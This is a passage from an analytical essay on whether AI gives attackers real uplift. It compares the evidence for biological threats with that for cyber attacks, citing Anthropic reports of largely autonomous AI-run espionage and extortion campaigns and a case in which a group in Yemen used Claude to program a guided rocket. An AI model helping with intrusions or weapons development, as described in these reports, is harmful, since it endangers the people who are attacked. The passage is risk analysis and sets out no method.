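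Other parts of the British package are more relevant to the dispute. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports another £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, and £120 million more for testing and research at the UK AI Security Institute. A trial large enough to detect a doubling would need about 640 people. If costs grew in proportion to size, it would cost about $8 million (£6 million), or 5% of the institute's new money. It could cost less, since Righetti says most of the costs are fixed. Lack of money is therefore not a good reason to forgo such a trial, though finding 640 volunteers and enough laboratory space would be hard.

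### Why evidence comes faster from cyber attacks

Attackers already use AI against computer systems, which gives some idea of what happens when models acquire a dangerous skill. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. The company said that by September 2026 this practice had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Its 2026 cases included espionage, data theft and extortion by suspected state groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. The company judged that some of these campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

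These cases are good evidence that attackers use AI for serious work, but weaker evidence of how much difference it makes. The later operations were only partly autonomous, since people still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. Anthropic estimates uplift from the speed, scale and depth of an attack, but as with its biology cases, it had no comparison group and chose the most notable examples.

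People can check claims about cyber attacks much sooner than claims about biological ones. Breaking into a practice network is close to the real task, so agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute can test new models as they appear and compare them with older ones. Victims often discover a break-in, and investigators can study the traces it left. People can also find software flaws before anyone exploits them. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reported that governments and companies rushed in October 2026 to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped to find (the article prints euros for pounds). According to Eastern Eye, the British government took some websites offline as a precaution after researchers discovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language widely used for websites, and nobody had reported a successful attack.

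The number of attempts makes an even bigger difference to how soon uplift would be noticed. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attacks a year and 2%, or 20, succeed. If AI doubles the success rate, about 40 will succeed the next year, an increase that would be hard to put down to chance. If there is only one biological attempt a year with the same 2% chance, doubling it means one success every 25 years on average instead of every 50. The relative uplift is identical, but in the second case it could take a lifetime to notice.

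The cyber record therefore supports taking capability trends seriously. It weakens the general claim that skills shown in tests won't carry over to real attacks, or that attackers will be slow to adopt new tools. If Anthropic is right, methods that a suspected state group used in 2025 reached lone individuals within ten months. A developer that sees its model improve quickly at a dangerous task has good reason to prepare before incidents occur.

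But the differences that make cyber evidence arrive faster also make cyber attacks easier for AI to improve. A model connected to the right software can carry out much of an attack itself, get immediate feedback on whether a step worked and try again with little effort. One of the breaches Anthropic described took only hours from first access to large-scale theft. In the Active Site trial, the median participant with AI needed about a month just to complete cell culture. Cyber crime is also profitable, so many people had a motive before AI made it easier, whereas few people seem to want to start an epidemic.

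In another of Anthropic's cases, a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers while developing a guided rocket. Its field test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Claude's help with the programming wasn't enough to produce a working weapon, at least on that occasion. But the group could learn from the failure, so one bad test doesn't show that the help was useless.

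Biology would become more like computer security if a model could order an experiment from an automated laboratory, read the result and revise its plan without a skilled person at the bench. Researchers could test for this by repeating the novice trial with an extra group that used such a laboratory only for harmless tasks. If that group did much better than novices working by hand, novices' lack of laboratory skill, which sceptics cite as a barrier, would offer much less protection.
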